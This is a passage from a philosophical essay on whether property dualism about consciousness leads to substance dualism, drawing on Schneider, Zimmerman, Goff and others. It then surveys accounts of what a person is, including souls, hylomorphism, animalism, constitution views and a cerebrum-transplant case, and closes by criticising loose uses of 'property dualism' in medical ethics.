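Schneider's argument, published in its final form in 2012, begins with what it is for a thing to have a property. According to the bundle theory of substance, a thing is just a collection of properties, held together by a relation that Bertrand Russell called "compresence". Schneider asks why a bundle that includes an irreducible toothache should count as physical. Either the woman's experiences form a bundle of their own, which would be an immaterial mind, or they belong to a hybrid bundle with her weight and her brain activity, which would be no more physical than non-physical. Schneider thinks that accepting either option means giving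 up the claim that all substances are physical.

A property dualist could say that experiences are accidental features of the brain, as being cool is an accidental feature of an elephant that has just had a bath. Schneider finds this odd, because property dualists take experience to be as basic as mass and charge, which determine what kind of particle a particle is. If experiences are accidental, then experience is a basic property that does not make anything the kind of thing it is.

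The other theory she considers adds a substratum that supports the properties. A substratum has no character of its own, so it is hard to see what would make the woman's substratum physical, or how it could make her physical. Physicists do not mention substrata. Being in space is not enough to make something physical, because Lowe's persons and the ghosts in stories are in space too. It seems that a substratum could be physical only because of the properties it supports, and these include the ache, which is nonphysical according to property dualism.

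Eric Yang replied in 2015 that both theories treat properties as ingredients of things, and that property dualists need not do so. On a *relational* theory, a thing has a property by standing in a relation to something outside it. On this view, a brain is not partly made of its ache, just as a member of a club is not partly made of the club. So the brain can be wholly physical even if the ache is not. Yang also argues that Schneider's conclusion does not follow even if properties are ingredients.

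The relational reply shows that property dualists may not be able to stay neutral about what properties are. *Property dualists shouldn't be nominalists about properties* (2024) makes a related point about nominalism, the view that properties are not entities in addition to the things that have them. It considers several forms of nominalism and argues that none fits well with property dualism, partly because each makes it hard to say what would make a property mental.

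Much of this dispute seems to be about the word "physical". If a physical thing must have only physical properties, then property dualists contradict themselves when they call the brain physical, but they don't use the word that way. If a physical thing must only be made entirely of physical parts, then a brain in pain is still physical, because the pain is not a part of it in the way that a nerve cell is.

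Robert Francescotti examined several such definitions in 2001 and concluded that, on any plausible one, people who deny that mental properties are physical must also deny that mental *particulars* are physical. This may be less damaging than it sounds, because philosophers usually count individual events as particulars. If the woman's toothache on Tuesday is an event, and an event is a thing's having a property at a time, then property dualists already accept that it is non-physical, as Schneider herself points out. But an event is not a substance, so it does not follow that whatever has the toothache is non-physical.

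Two of Schneider's arguments do not depend on any theory of substance. The first is that God could make brains just by putting the particles in place, but would also have to add experiences to make minds. The second is that a brain could exist without any experience, but a mind could not. Schneider concludes from each difference that no mind is a brain.

These arguments have a weakness, because parallel arguments would show that a husband is something distinct from a man. To make a husband, God would have to make a man and also make him married, and a man can be unmarried while a husband cannot. Yet a husband is just a man, described by a fact about him that could have been otherwise. "Mind" could likewise be a word for a brain that happens to be conscious. Weir similarly objects that Schneider seems to presuppose that the mind is a substance, which is what she needs to show.

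Her last argument comes from Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Property dualists agree that nothing in the workings of the brain explains the ache, which is why they believe in basic laws linking the two. Schneider asks why they still think a brain is a suitable thing to have an ache. She quotes Alvin Plantinga, who compares the idea of a physical thing with thoughts to the idea of the number seven weighing five pounds. But we can see that a number could not weigh anything, whereas we seem only to fail to see how a brain could be in pain. A property dualist can admit this failure and say that the basic laws make up for it.

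Schneider tries to make substance dualism easier to accept for people she has persuaded. The immaterial bundle would be in the same place as the brain and would depend on it through the same laws that property dualists already accept. It would also add nothing to what exists beyond the properties, since on the bundle theory a substance is only a construction out of properties. But this last point makes her conclusion rather modest, because if the immaterial substance is only the woman's experiences occurring together, property dualists already believed in everything it contains.

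### A brain with one atom fewer

Zimmerman's 2010 argument starts from the fact that brains have no exact edges. Suppose Brain is a collection of atoms that fits the word "brain" as well as anything in the woman's skull does, and Brain-minus is the same collection without one of its surface atoms. Nothing in anatomy or in the meaning of "brain" favours one over the other. Since there are many such atoms, many overlapping objects are equally good candidates for being her brain. Peter Unger raised this puzzle in 1980, using the example of a cloud, and called it "the problem of the many".

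For most purposes the puzzle is harmless. Babaei (2026), in *From the Vagueness of Material Objects to Emergent Substance Dualism*, explains why Zimmerman thinks experience is an exception. It is strictly true that a woman's body weighs 70 kilograms only if every candidate for being her body weighs exactly that. Otherwise it is only roughly true, which is usually good enough. But when her tooth hurts, it is strictly true that she is in pain, so if she is her brain, every candidate for being her brain would have to be in pain.

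A physicalist may be able to accept this, because on most physicalist views being in pain is as loosely defined as being a brain. For the property dualist, a basic law of nature produces the pain, and that law must determine which object has it. Zimmerman also assumes that being in pain is a way the subject is, not a relation between the subject and a mental object, so the law must assign the pain to the subject itself.

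If the law applies to all the candidates, Brain and Brain-minus are both in pain, and so are the rest. Many things in the dentist's chair are then suffering, and it is unclear which of them the woman means by "I". It would also be a strange coincidence if a law of nature linked experience to exactly those objects that fit the English word "brain". If the law applies to only one candidate, the pain might belong to Brain and not to Brain-minus, or to some much smaller object inside them both. The woman is then an object with exact boundaries that no anatomist has described. Zimmerman calls this "speculative" materialism, and thinks that people who accept it have little reason to look down on belief in souls.

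Like Hasker, he prefers the view that a sufficiently complex brain generates a soul. On this view, the soul is what feels the pain, and a soul without parts has no vague boundaries.

Penelope Mackie replied in 2011 that vagueness does not disqualify ordinary objects such as brains and bodies. Babaei reports that Mackie distinguishes primary from derivative thinkers. On this view, one exactly bounded part of the woman has the pain in the primary sense, and her whole body has it derivatively, by containing that part. Similarly, a car can be loud because its horn is loud, regardless of exactly where the car ends.

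Babaei objects that if "I" refers to a derivative thinker, people lose the immediate relation they seem to have to their own experiences. This is not very convincing, since a person who digests with a stomach really digests. Babaei's other objection seems better: distinguishing derivative from non-derivative thinkers puts the many thinkers in order without reducing their number.

Mackie also argues that speculative materialism is more attractive than Zimmerman allows. She aims only to show that property dualists are not forced into substance dualism. This seems right, because property dualists already believe that laws of nature determine which experiences occur, and they can add that the laws also determine exactly which object has them. An unfamiliar collection of atoms is a surprising candidate for the object that has experiences, but a soul is surprising too. Weir similarly holds that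 Zimmerman's argument is only as strong as the claim that exactly bounded physical objects are less plausible than immaterial ones.

Babaei thinks that such an object would differ so much from ordinary material things that whether to call it physical or a soul would be largely a matter of words. This goes too far. Unlike a soul without parts, Brain is made of atoms, has a weight, and would not exist if there were no matter.

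Luke Roelofs accepts a consequence that others try to avoid, that each human body contains millions of overlapping minds. On this view, "Manyism", the minds share their experiences. Babaei objects that one person's toothache would then matter millions of times more than it seems to. But if all these minds share a single ache, there is only one ache to relieve, and it is not obvious that morality requires us to count sufferers rather than aches.

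A version of the problem also arises for souls. If Brain is complex enough to generate a soul, so is Brain-minus, and there should be a soul for each. Zimmerman answers that the overlapping candidates all generate the same soul, and that each is sufficient to do so. In *A Divine Alternative to Zimmerman's Emergent Dualism*, Hershenov (2023) finds this dubious and points out that materialists could use the same strategy.

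However, producing a soul does seem to differ from having a pain. When twelve people push a car that any ten of them could have moved, many overlapping groups are each enough to move it, but only one car moves. Likewise, if a soul is a separate thing that the brain produces, many causes can produce a single soul. But if the brain itself has the pain, every candidate for causing the pain is also a candidate for having it. This gives Zimmerman a modest advantage over a materialist whose laws allow many overlapping objects to have the pain, though not over one whose laws pick out a single object.

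Hershenov's other objection is more troublesome. The brain's two hemispheres do not overlap, and each might be able to sustain consciousness if surgeons transplanted it into a separate body. So each ought to be able to generate a soul. Something must then prevent the hemispheres in an ordinary head from producing two souls, without also preventing the whole brain from producing one. Hershenov concludes that it is better to suppose that God creates each soul and decides how many there are. That would solve the problem only for people willing to appeal to God, and Zimmerman wanted a soul that arises without special intervention.

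### Sharp boundaries and panpsychism

Goff also argues from vagueness, but he thinks it should lead property dualists to panpsychism. He assumes a popular theory that vagueness is always a matter of language. On this theory, "tall" is vague because nobody has decided whether it means at least six feet, at least six feet one, or some other exact height. But there does not seem to be a similar choice of exact meanings for "conscious", in the sense of having any inner life at all. A functionalist could suggest some, but property dualists deny that consciousness is a function. They also hold that the concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is, so if there were several exact meanings, we should be able to find them by reflection. It follows that there are no borderline cases of having an inner life.

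Goff imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt by adjusting one particle at a time. If the woman is conscious, the salt is not, and there are no borderline cases of consciousness, then at some point a tiny change to a single particle ends her consciousness. A basic law of nature would have to specify that exact point. Goff compares this to discovering that a blue balloon turns pink only if it contains exact percentages of three kinds of elastic and reaches a diameter specified to a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Nobody would accept that as a basic law. He thinks property dualists should conclude that there is no such point, and that the pillar of salt is conscious too. The same reasoning applies to a rabbit that God gradually turns into a table.

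This is an unusual kind of panpsychism. Most panpsychists say that the smallest particles have experience and that tables do not. Goff's argument works only for objects with very many particles, since a law that required at least four particles for consciousness would not be absurd. So it implies that tables are conscious but leaves open whether particles are.

One could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the theory that vagueness is always linguistic, or by accepting the sharp boundary. Accepting the boundary may be easier than Goff suggests, because simple laws can have sharp consequences. A rocket escapes from the Earth only if it exceeds a certain speed, so a tiny difference in speed can determine whether it escapes, although the law of gravity is not specifically about rockets. Similarly, if consciousness depends on some quantity that varies smoothly, a simple law could make it disappear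 at an exact point without listing particles. Nobody knows of such a law, but the other basic laws that property dualists believe in are also unknown.

Hershenov asks why a soul that arises from a brain should "wink out" when the brain loses one more atom. Goff asks essentially the same question about Lot's wife. So if the sharp boundary is unacceptable, it counts against Zimmerman's substance dualism as well as property dualism.

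### What Chalmers has said about substances

Chalmers meant his property dualism to be neutral about substances, but he seems to have become more open to immaterial ones since his 1996 book. Schneider reports that in an August 2009 email Chalmers described himself as "reasonably sympathetic but agnostic" about substance dualism.

Weir adds that Chalmers has suggested that the serious options for people who reject physicalism are various kinds of panpsychism and substance dualism. That list leaves out property dualism combined with physical substances, so Chalmers seems to have come to rank substance dualism above it. This doesn't mean he accepts substance dualism, since panpsychism is also on the list.

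### What sort of substance would follow

Weir's argument works only with the independence definition of substance. If it succeeds, there is something non-physical that could exist without anything else, but this thing might last only an instant. The argument doesn't show that one mind persists through a whole life, which the persistence definition would require for the mind to be a substance.

Schneider uses "substance" to mean the entire object, with all its properties. Her argument does not require that this object could exist without a body, and a hybrid bundle of weight, brain activity and experience presumably could not. Someone could therefore accept her conclusion without believing in a soul as Descartes understood it.

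Zimmerman's argument requires that a single thing has the experiences, which is closer to the persistence definition. But the puzzle about Brain and Brain-minus arises at each moment separately, so showing that the same soul is there from one day to the next requires a further argument. The puzzle also does not show that the soul could outlast the brain, although Spackman counts Zimmerman's view among those on which a person could in principle survive death.

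Even if one of these arguments were sound, property dualism and substance dualism would still be different claims. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but the first description is about sides and the second is about angles. A person can know that a triangle fits the first without having worked out that it fits the second. Similarly, "pain is something over and above the physical" is about what pain is, and "an immaterial thing feels the pain" is about what has it. A critic who thinks that a philosopher who asserts the first is committed to the second has to supply the argument.

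## Accounts of what a person is

A theory of what has experiences does not settle what a person is. Even if one of these arguments showed that an immaterial thing feels the woman's toothache, we would not know whether she *is* that thing or whether it is only a part of her, as her heart is. If her brain feels the ache instead, the same question arises about her brain.

### Three questions about persons

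The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates the question of what we are from the question of what makes something a person. The first is about our basic features, such as whether we are made of matter, whether we have parts, and where our boundaries lie. The second is about what we have that a snail lacks. If a person is anything that can think about itself, then an animal, a soul and a robot could all be persons, and we would still have to find out which of these we are.

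What a person is and what gives her moral status are separate questions. A being has moral status if others must respect its interests or existence for its own sake. DeGrazia and Millum hold in *Personal Identity Theory* that a foetus has no moral status until it can feel something, but that each of us may once have been such a foetus. In the same way, every voter was once a child with no right to vote.

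Writers on ethics often blur this distinction by using "person" as a technical term for anything with full moral status. Holm (2025) does so openly in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*. The usage is harmless if a writer keeps to it, but "embryos are not persons" can then be a claim about what embryos can do or about how we may treat them.

### Boethius and Locke

In the early sixth century, the Roman philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. In 1694, Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places.

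Both definitions cover ordinary adults, but they differ on newborn babies, who cannot yet reason. A baby may already be a person by Boethius's definition, because a thing can have a rational nature before it can reason, much as a kitten is a hunter by nature before it can hunt. The "substance view" of persons in bioethics builds on this idea. The baby is not yet a person by Locke's definition, as most philosophers understand it. Some later definitions fall in between. Roderick Chisholm required only that a thing be capable of acquiring the relevant mental abilities, and David Wiggins required only that it belong to a kind whose healthy adult members typically have them.

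Neither Boethius nor Locke tells us what persons are made of. Boethius's "substance" need not be a soul, since a horse is also a substance in Aristotle's sense. His definition does exclude the view that a person is a mere bundle of perceptions, which Locke's leaves open. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, complains that we cannot tell from Locke's account whether we are material or immaterial.

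### A stage or a kind

A teenager who turns twenty stops being a teenager but goes on existing. On the usual view, a dog cannot stop being a dog and go on existing, because "dog" names the kind of thing it is. Philosophers call words like "teenager" *phase sortals* and words like "dog" *substance sortals*, and they disagree about which of the two "person" is.

If "person" refers to a stage in a human being's life, the human being exists first and becomes a person when it develops the right abilities. If it refers to a kind of thing defined by those abilities, a new thing comes into existence when they appear, and that thing was never a baby. Holm describes a third position, in which "person" refers to a kind that every human being belongs to from the start.

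DeGrazia and Millum object to the view that we are essentially persons and that mental abilities define what a person is. They think a person needs some implicit life story, which most children have by the age of three or four. On this view, none of us was ever a newborn, which they find incredible. They also argue that someone in the early stages of dementia can reasonably fear the late stages for their own sake, which makes sense only if they will still exist when they no longer have a life story.

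Marya Schechtman avoids both problems by defining persons partly in social terms. On her account, newborns and people with severe dementia are persons because others treat them as members of a family and a community. DeGrazia and Millum reply that if a society did not regard newborns as members, her account would imply that its adults had never been newborns, even though ours had.

It is simpler to treat "person" as a word for a stage, because we can then say that the woman was once a baby and not yet a person. Holm finds this odd as well, because killing her would have been permissible one day and forbidden the next. But this follows only if being a person is the only thing that protects a human being from being killed. Someone who thinks the capacity to suffer also matters can accept the stage reading without this result.

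### Persons as souls, or as souls with bodies

On the account usually attributed to Descartes, a person is her soul, and her body is something she uses. Pawl (2023), in *Scholastic Hylomorphism and Dean Zimmerman*, follows Zimmerman in calling this *pure* dualism, and points out that nobody, strictly speaking, would ever have seen or touched her. She exists for exactly as long as her soul does, but we can't work out from the account when a soul begins or ends.

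Oderberg notes in *Hylemorphic Dualism* that Descartes does not always simply equate the person with the soul, and that in one work he describes human beings as composed of soul and body. In the *Sixth Meditation*, Descartes also denies that he is in his body merely as a sailor is in a ship, because he feels pain when his body is injured, whereas a sailor only sees damage to the ship.

Locke and Kant raised a difficulty for the view that we are souls. If nobody can perceive a soul, then for all a woman knows, one soul had her thoughts yesterday and another with the same memories replaced it overnight. If we are souls, the woman who existed yesterday would then have ceased to exist without anyone noticing.

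Swinburne is a *composite* dualist: he holds that a person is a soul and a body together. On his view, the woman weighs 70 kilograms because her body does, and she thinks because her soul does. Pawl compares this to a computer, which can burn a disc because one of its components can. The woman exists as long as her soul does, with or without a body. Like pure dualism, this account does not by itself determine when a soul begins to exist.

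Composite dualism allows people to see and touch the woman in the chair, but it creates a puzzle about thinking. Olson observes that if souls are the things that think, and we think, then we would seem to be souls. A composite dualist can reply that the woman thinks by having a part that thinks. But then there appear to be two thinkers in the chair, the woman and her soul.

### Aquinas and the soul as form

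Aristotle held that a living thing is matter organised by a form, and that its soul is that form. On this view, known as hylomorphism, a soul is what makes some matter into a living oak or a living human being. Aquinas adopted this view and held that a person is a living human body whose form is their soul. He wrote in a commentary on Paul's First Letter to the Corinthians that "my soul is not I".

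This view avoids the puzzle about two thinkers, at least while the woman is alive. According to Pawl, the soul does not think on this view. The woman thinks in virtue of having a soul, just as an object is heavy in virtue of its mass, although the mass is not itself a heavy object.

According to hylomorphism, a person begins when her matter first has a human form. Aquinas placed this some weeks after conception, while many of his modern followers place it at conception. Hylomorphists disagree about whether a person survives death. Aquinas believed that the human soul does, but if a person is not her soul, it does not follow that she survives too. Oderberg thinks that a person can exist through the soul alone, but only if she has had a body at some time.

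He argues for this by holding that reasoning is an essentially immaterial operation, so human nature, being rational, is also essentially immaterial. He concludes that it does not depend on matter for its existence. This does not obviously follow, since a soul might do something immaterial and still need a body to exist, as it does on Hasker's account.

The argument is about reasoning, not pain. Oderberg agrees with Chalmers that nobody can explain experience in physical terms, but he thinks philosophers were wrong to make consciousness the central problem of the mind. For Aquinas, animals feel pain with bodily organs, and he did not think animals' souls survive death. A hylomorphist could therefore treat the woman's toothache as bodily and her thoughts about it as immaterial.

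Philosophers dispute whether hylomorphism is a form of substance dualism, partly because its defenders describe it so differently. Oderberg presents it as the best kind of dualism, while *Hylemorphic Animalism* presents it as a version of the view that we are animals. According to Zimmerman, a substance dualist must believe that each person who thinks has or is something lacking many of the properties that bodies share with unthinking objects, and that this thing is responsible for the person's mental life. He doubts that Aquinas clearly meets the second condition. David Armstrong believed in universals, such as a structure that many brains can share, and these help to explain in an abstract way how people think, but nobody called him a dualist for that reason. If the soul is only the structure of a living body, it explains thought in much the same abstract way.

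Pawl replies that Aquinas believed much more about the soul than Armstrong did about universals. For Aquinas, each soul belongs to one person, exists where that person does, and can survive death with some of its mental powers. But Pawl accepts that the view is somewhere between dualism and materialism, and adds that many hylomorphists would gladly give up the name "substance dualism", because they do not regard form and matter as two substances that combine to make a third.

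Whether Aquinas was a substance dualist seems to depend on whether he thought the soul could exist on its own, as the independence definition of substance requires. A structure cannot exist without something that has it, so a soul that was only a structure would not be a substance. A soul that can exist without the body looks like a substance, even if it is naturally a part of something else. The case for calling Aquinas a substance dualist therefore rests mainly on his belief that the soul survives death, and a hylomorphist who rejected that belief would have little reason to accept the label.

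### Two less traditional dualists

Lowe thought that a person is a single thing without parts, distinct from her body but sharing many of its physical properties. If her body weighs 70 kilograms and is visible, she literally weighs 70 kilograms and is visible too. He argued that a thing can have mass without having parts, since an electron has mass and, according to current physics, no smaller parts. But a person is not literally made of molecules, although her body is.

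He argues that a person has no parts. If she had exactly the same parts as her body, she would *be* her body, and nothing else could plausibly be a part of her. Philosophers who think that a statue and the bronze it is made of are two things with the same parts will reject the first premise.

Lowe believed he could answer the worry that souls might secretly replace one another. He said that if persons are visible, a hidden exchange of persons is as fanciful as a hidden exchange of tables. This is not very convincing. On his own account, a person has her weight and height only because her body has them, so a different person who took over the same body would look just the same.

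Something made of parts usually ends when the parts come apart. Lowe thought that persons have no parts, and he concluded that no condition settles exactly when a person begins or ends. But he also compared raising a child to making a vase out of clay, in that persons use language and company to shape the biological material of their children into new persons. This suggests that a person begins some time after birth, which would bring back the problem that none of us was ever a newborn.

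Hasker holds that the brain produces the soul, much as a magnet produces a magnetic field. On his view, a conscious subject begins when the developing brain first produces a soul and ends when the brain stops sustaining that soul, unless God then keeps it in existence.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and under experimental conditions the patients then seem to have two separate spheres of consciousness. DeGrazia and Millum ask why cutting tissue should divide an immaterial soul. Their objection is weaker if the brain generates the soul, because dividing the brain might well divide what it generates. But a soul that can divide no longer seems to be the indivisible thing that Descartes and Robinson argued for.

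### Animals, statues and brains

The remaining accounts do without souls. Animalism, which Olson defends, is the view that each of us is a human organism. The woman does not merely have an animal body or live inside one. There is an animal in the chair, and she is that animal. She began at conception, or shortly afterwards when the embryo could no longer split into twins, and she will end when the animal dies. (A few animalists think she would go on existing for a while as a corpse.)

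Animalism, the view that we are animals, is compatible with Locke's definition of "person", though people often mistake it for a rival definition. Even if we are animals, there might be persons who are not animals, such as gods, and human animals who are not persons, such as embryos or patients who have permanently lost all mental capacities. Nor does animalism imply that we are *merely* animals. Olson points out that Descartes was a philosopher but not merely a philosopher, since he was also a mathematician and a Frenchman. An animal can likewise have properties that do not follow from its being an animal.

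Constitution theorists agree that the woman is made of the same matter as an animal but deny that she is identical to that animal. Baker gives the example of a statue and the piece of marble that makes it up. The marble existed before the statue, so the two cannot be identical. In the same way, an organism makes up the woman but existed before her.

In *Human Persons as Social Entities*, Baker holds that a person begins when the organism can support a *first-person perspective*. At first this requires only consciousness and the ability to behave purposefully, which many other mammals also have. But a human infant also has the capacity to develop the ability to think of herself *as* herself, which children acquire as they learn a language. Because a person has a first-person perspective essentially, she ceases to exist when she permanently loses it, even if the organism lives on.

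Baker can treat persons as a kind while avoiding part of the problem about newborns, because on her account a conscious baby is already a person, although an early foetus is not. But to explain why a baby is a person and an equally conscious ape is not, she has to appeal to what the baby will be able to do later. In this respect her account is closer to Boethius's than to Locke's.

Baker writes that we are "fully animals". Olson calls this "salesman's hype". If a person is not identical with any animal, he says, she is something other than an animal, and it would be clearer to admit it. Philosophers on both sides of this dispute say "we are animals" but mean different things by it.

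Jeff McMahan's embodied-mind view is that each of us is a mind realised in part of a brain. We begin when the foetal brain becomes able to support consciousness, which he places between 22 and 30 weeks after conception, and we end when the relevant part of the brain permanently loses this ability. Because any capacity for experience is enough for us to survive, the woman could survive into late dementia, when she would no longer be a person in Locke's sense. For McMahan too, then, "person" refers to a stage of our existence.

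DeGrazia and Millum find this plausible but ask what such a mind is. They deny that it is simply a part of the brain, because that part could stay in the skull after it had stopped working. They also deny that it is like a computer program, because a program is an abstract thing that many machines can run at once, and there could not be many of the same mind. They prefer to say that an organism constitutes the mind whenever the organism has the capacity for consciousness. This combines McMahan's account of when we begin and cease to exist with Baker's idea of constitution.

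### A transplanted cerebrum

An imaginary operation shows how these accounts differ. Memory, thought and character depend mostly on the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, while lower parts keep a person breathing. In the version that DeGrazia and Millum discuss, surgeons move Alfred's cerebrum into the head of Bill, whose own cerebrum they have already removed. Alfred's original body keeps breathing but has no mental life. The man who wakes up in Bill's body remembers Alfred's past, has Alfred's plans, and believes he is Alfred.

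McMahan answers that Alfred is right, because Alfred is a mind, the mind has moved, and the breathing body is no longer his. A constitution theorist will presumably agree, since an organism that used to constitute Bill now constitutes Alfred. For Baker, this depends on whether Alfred's first-person perspective is the one that continues. This is a poor test, because we could hardly know whether it is the same perspective without knowing whether he is the same person.

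If surgeons transplant Alfred's cerebrum into Bill's head, Olson thinks that Alfred stays behind. A detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is, so the surgeons have moved an organ from one animal to another. If Alfred is an animal, he is the one still breathing without a cerebrum, and the man who wakes up is Bill, with a new cerebrum and false memories.

For Descartes and Swinburne, Alfred is wherever his soul is. The waking man's memories are good evidence that the soul followed the cerebrum, but they do not prove it, because the soul might have stayed with the old body or gone with neither. Lowe would also have treated continuity of memory and action as evidence but not proof. Hasker has more reason to expect the soul to follow the cerebrum, because if Alfred's cerebrum generates his soul, the two should stay together. But if the surgeons stopped all activity in the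 cerebrum during the transfer, the soul might cease to exist, and it is not obvious that the one generated afterwards would be Alfred's.

A hylomorphist has to decide which matter Alfred's soul still organises. The old body circulates blood and heals its wounds, so something seems to organise it as a single living thing. If that is Alfred's soul, he is still there, though severely injured. But the soul also enables him to reason, and only the man in Bill's body can do that. A hylomorphist who concludes that the soul has moved must explain what keeps the old body alive.

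Most people who hear the story think that Alfred has moved. This counts against animalism, but it does not favour belief in souls, because McMahan's account also implies that Alfred has moved, and does so without souls and more straightforwardly than Descartes's account.

It may not count very heavily against animalism either. Olson notes that in real life, someone with all of Alfred's memories is always Alfred, so we may be applying a reliable rule to a case it does not fit. The rule does fail in cases like Alexandra's, where two people each receive half of her cerebrum, because they cannot both be her. Opponents of animalism can add that mental continuity is enough only when there is a single successor. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred would then survive if one half of his cerebrum were preserved and the other destroyed, and would cease to exist if both were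 preserved, which is very hard to believe.

Animalists can also point to real cases. Parents looking at an ultrasound of a 12-week-old foetus usually think they are seeing their child, although no adult has any mental connection with a foetus of that age. Relatives of a patient who has permanently lost consciousness may feel that his life has lost its value, but they do not usually think a different being is lying in his bed.

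Some philosophers hold that Alfred is an animal and that he goes with his cerebrum when it is transplanted. Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, calls this view "new animalism". On this view, the surgeons cut the animal down to the size of a cerebrum, carry it across the room and give it new parts. This would mean that an animal can exist for a time without being an animal, and that the breathing body left behind is not the animal that was there before the operation. I find both consequences harder to accept than either of the answers the view is supposed to reconcile.

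### The problem of the thinking animal

The main argument for animalism does not depend on imaginary operations. Applied to the woman in the dentist's chair, Olson's version runs:

1. There is a human animal in the chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. The woman is the one and only thing in the chair that is thinking.
4. So the woman is that animal.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Few people deny that there are animals. Idealists do, and so do philosophers who believe that nothing can survive the loss of any part, since organisms constantly exchange matter. Defenders of the constitution view cannot deny it because, as Olson remarks, without animals there would be nothing that animals constitute.

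A more popular reply is that the animal does not think. Sydney Shoemaker argues that a thing can have mental states only if it goes where its mental life goes, and that animals do not do this. *Shoemaker’s Problem of Too Many Thinkers* describes his example of a person under local anaesthetic who works on a difficult sum before, during and after being transferred to another body, and never notices the operation. Neither animal is present for the whole calculation, so Shoemaker concludes that neither was ever calculating. An animalist could answer that one animal began the sum and another finished it, as one clerk can finish a sum that another started.

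It is also odd to deny that a healthy human animal can use its brain to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an animal that could not do so to a zombie. Physicalists usually hold that zombies are impossible, so the denial is especially awkward for them. It is easier for substance dualists, who already hold that no material thing thinks. But their denial depends on the arguments for the soul, and a philosopher who is not persuaded by those arguments has no reason to reject the second premise.

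The other option is to accept that the animal thinks and say that the woman is a second thinker. Two beings in the chair would then have the same toothache. If the woman concluded that she was the person and not the animal, the animal would conclude the same about itself for the same reasons and be wrong, so it is hard to see how she could know which one she was. The animal would also meet Locke's definition of a person.

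Harold Noonan answers that the word "I" refers only to persons, and that only things that persist through mental continuity are persons. When the animal says "I am a person", it is therefore talking about the woman, and what it says is true. This removes the error, but it implies that a rational, self-conscious being in the chair is not a person. Olson objects that being a person would then have no psychological or moral importance.

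Baker holds instead that the animal thinks only derivatively, by constituting something that thinks in its own right. She calls constitution a relation of unity without identity, so she does not count the woman and the animal as two separate thinkers. McMahan can similarly say that the animal thinks only by having a part that thinks. Both replies resemble Mackie's distinction between primary and derivative thinkers, and here too it is not clear that only one thinker is left.

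Still, animalists have a similar problem. *Strategy for Animalism* (Lim 2018) sets out the main objection to their argument, which is that one can replace "animal" with "brain". The woman's brain is in the chair, it seems to be thinking, and she is the only thinker there, so she must be her brain. Animalists will reply that brains do not think, and that animals think with their brains as they walk with their legs. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens their objection to McMahan's claim that the animal thinks only by means of a part. The argument seems to show that everyone needs some account of which thing in the chair has thoughts in the primary sense, but it does not show that this thing must be the animal.

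### What a property dualist can say

Property dualists need such an account too, because the psychophysical laws they believe in must assign the woman's toothache to something. A property dualist who is also an animalist will say that the animal has the toothache, just as it has a weight. This is compatible with animalism, since Olson says explicitly that animals can have properties that aren't biological.

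A property dualist can also be a constitution theorist and say that the ache belongs primarily to the person the animal constitutes. Baker comes close to this view. She argues that no collection of third-person statements entails a thought such as "I wonder how I'm going to die", and that microphysics contains only third-person statements. This may not make her a property dualist in the full sense, because she denies only that *local* microphysical properties entail a first-person perspective. A physicalist could also reply, as with Mary, that the argument is about concepts. In *When Does a Person Begin?* (2005), Baker insists that we are material beings.

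A property dualist can also reject both views and agree with McMahan that the woman is a mind realised in part of a brain, while adding that the mind's experiences are something over and above the physical. In the table below, "optional" means that the account is compatible with property dualism and with its denial.

| What each of us is | Property dualism | Substance dualism |
|---|---|---|
| A soul (Descartes, as usually read) | Implied | Yes |
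| A soul and a body together (Swinburne) | Implied | Yes |
| A living body whose form is the soul (Aquinas) | Accepted, at least for reasoning | Disputed |
| A thing without parts, distinct from the body but with its weight and height (Lowe) | Accepted | Yes, though the person need not be immaterial |
| A conscious being whose soul the brain generates (Hasker) | Implied | Yes |
| An animal (Olson) | Optional | No |
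| A person whom an animal constitutes (Baker) | Optional | No |
| A mind realised in part of a brain (McMahan) | Optional | No |

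## How the two dualisms are confused in writing about persons

Most accounts of what a person is leave open at least one question about dualism, but writers on medical ethics and public policy often infer an answer anyway. Some describe property dualism as if it were physicalism, and others treat the "substance view" of persons as a belief in souls. A few examples can show that these confusions occur, but not how common they are.

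### The wetness of water

*Ethics and Personhood* is the published version of a 2001 talk at Stanford by the ethicist David Perry on what neuroscience implies for the beginning and end of life. Perry first rejects the view that mind and body are different substances, arguing that an immaterial soul would have no location and could never interact with the electrical and chemical activity of nerve cells. He then recommends "property dualism" as the most promising approach, and one that fits modern neuroscience. On his account, the mind is an emergent property of nerve cells that are not individually conscious, just as wetness is of water molecules and life is of molecules that are not alive.

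Comparing consciousness to wetness gets property dualism wrong. Property dualists think that brains need a further law to make them conscious, whereas water molecules need no further law to make them liquid. Chalmers rejected a similar comparison with liquidity for this reason. Life is no better as an example, because it once seemed to need an extra ingredient and turned out not to.

The word "emergent" makes the mistake easy to miss. In one sense, a property emerges whenever a whole has it and its parts do not. An arch can span a river, for example, although no single brick can. Every physicalist accepts this kind of emergence. Property dualists who say that consciousness emerges mean strong emergence, but Perry's examples illustrate only the ordinary kind. He could have said that the mind is a property of the brain as wetness is a property of water, but that would be physicalism.

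In Perry's defence, some philosophers use the term more loosely. Lumen Learning's *Property Dualism*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a "more demanding" property dualism from a weaker kind that includes non-reductive physicalism. On the weaker kind, copying all the world's physical properties would also reproduce the mental ones. Other writers call a similar view predicate dualism, and Tim Crane, cited in the chapter, doubts that the weaker view is really a dualism.

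Perry adds that property dualism is fully compatible with neuroscience, which is finding more and more correlations between mental states and brain states. This compatibility holds for both kinds of property dualism, because a property dualist who believes in psychophysical laws, like a physicalist, expects minds and brains to change together.

If Perry means the weaker view, he is a physicalist who has used a confusing name. If he means the more demanding one, his objection to souls also applies to his own view. He says that an immaterial mind could never interact with nerve cells, but it is just as hard to see how an immaterial *property* could. Lycan counted this objection equally against both dualisms. Perry can't use it to dismiss one and then recommend the other as free of difficulty.

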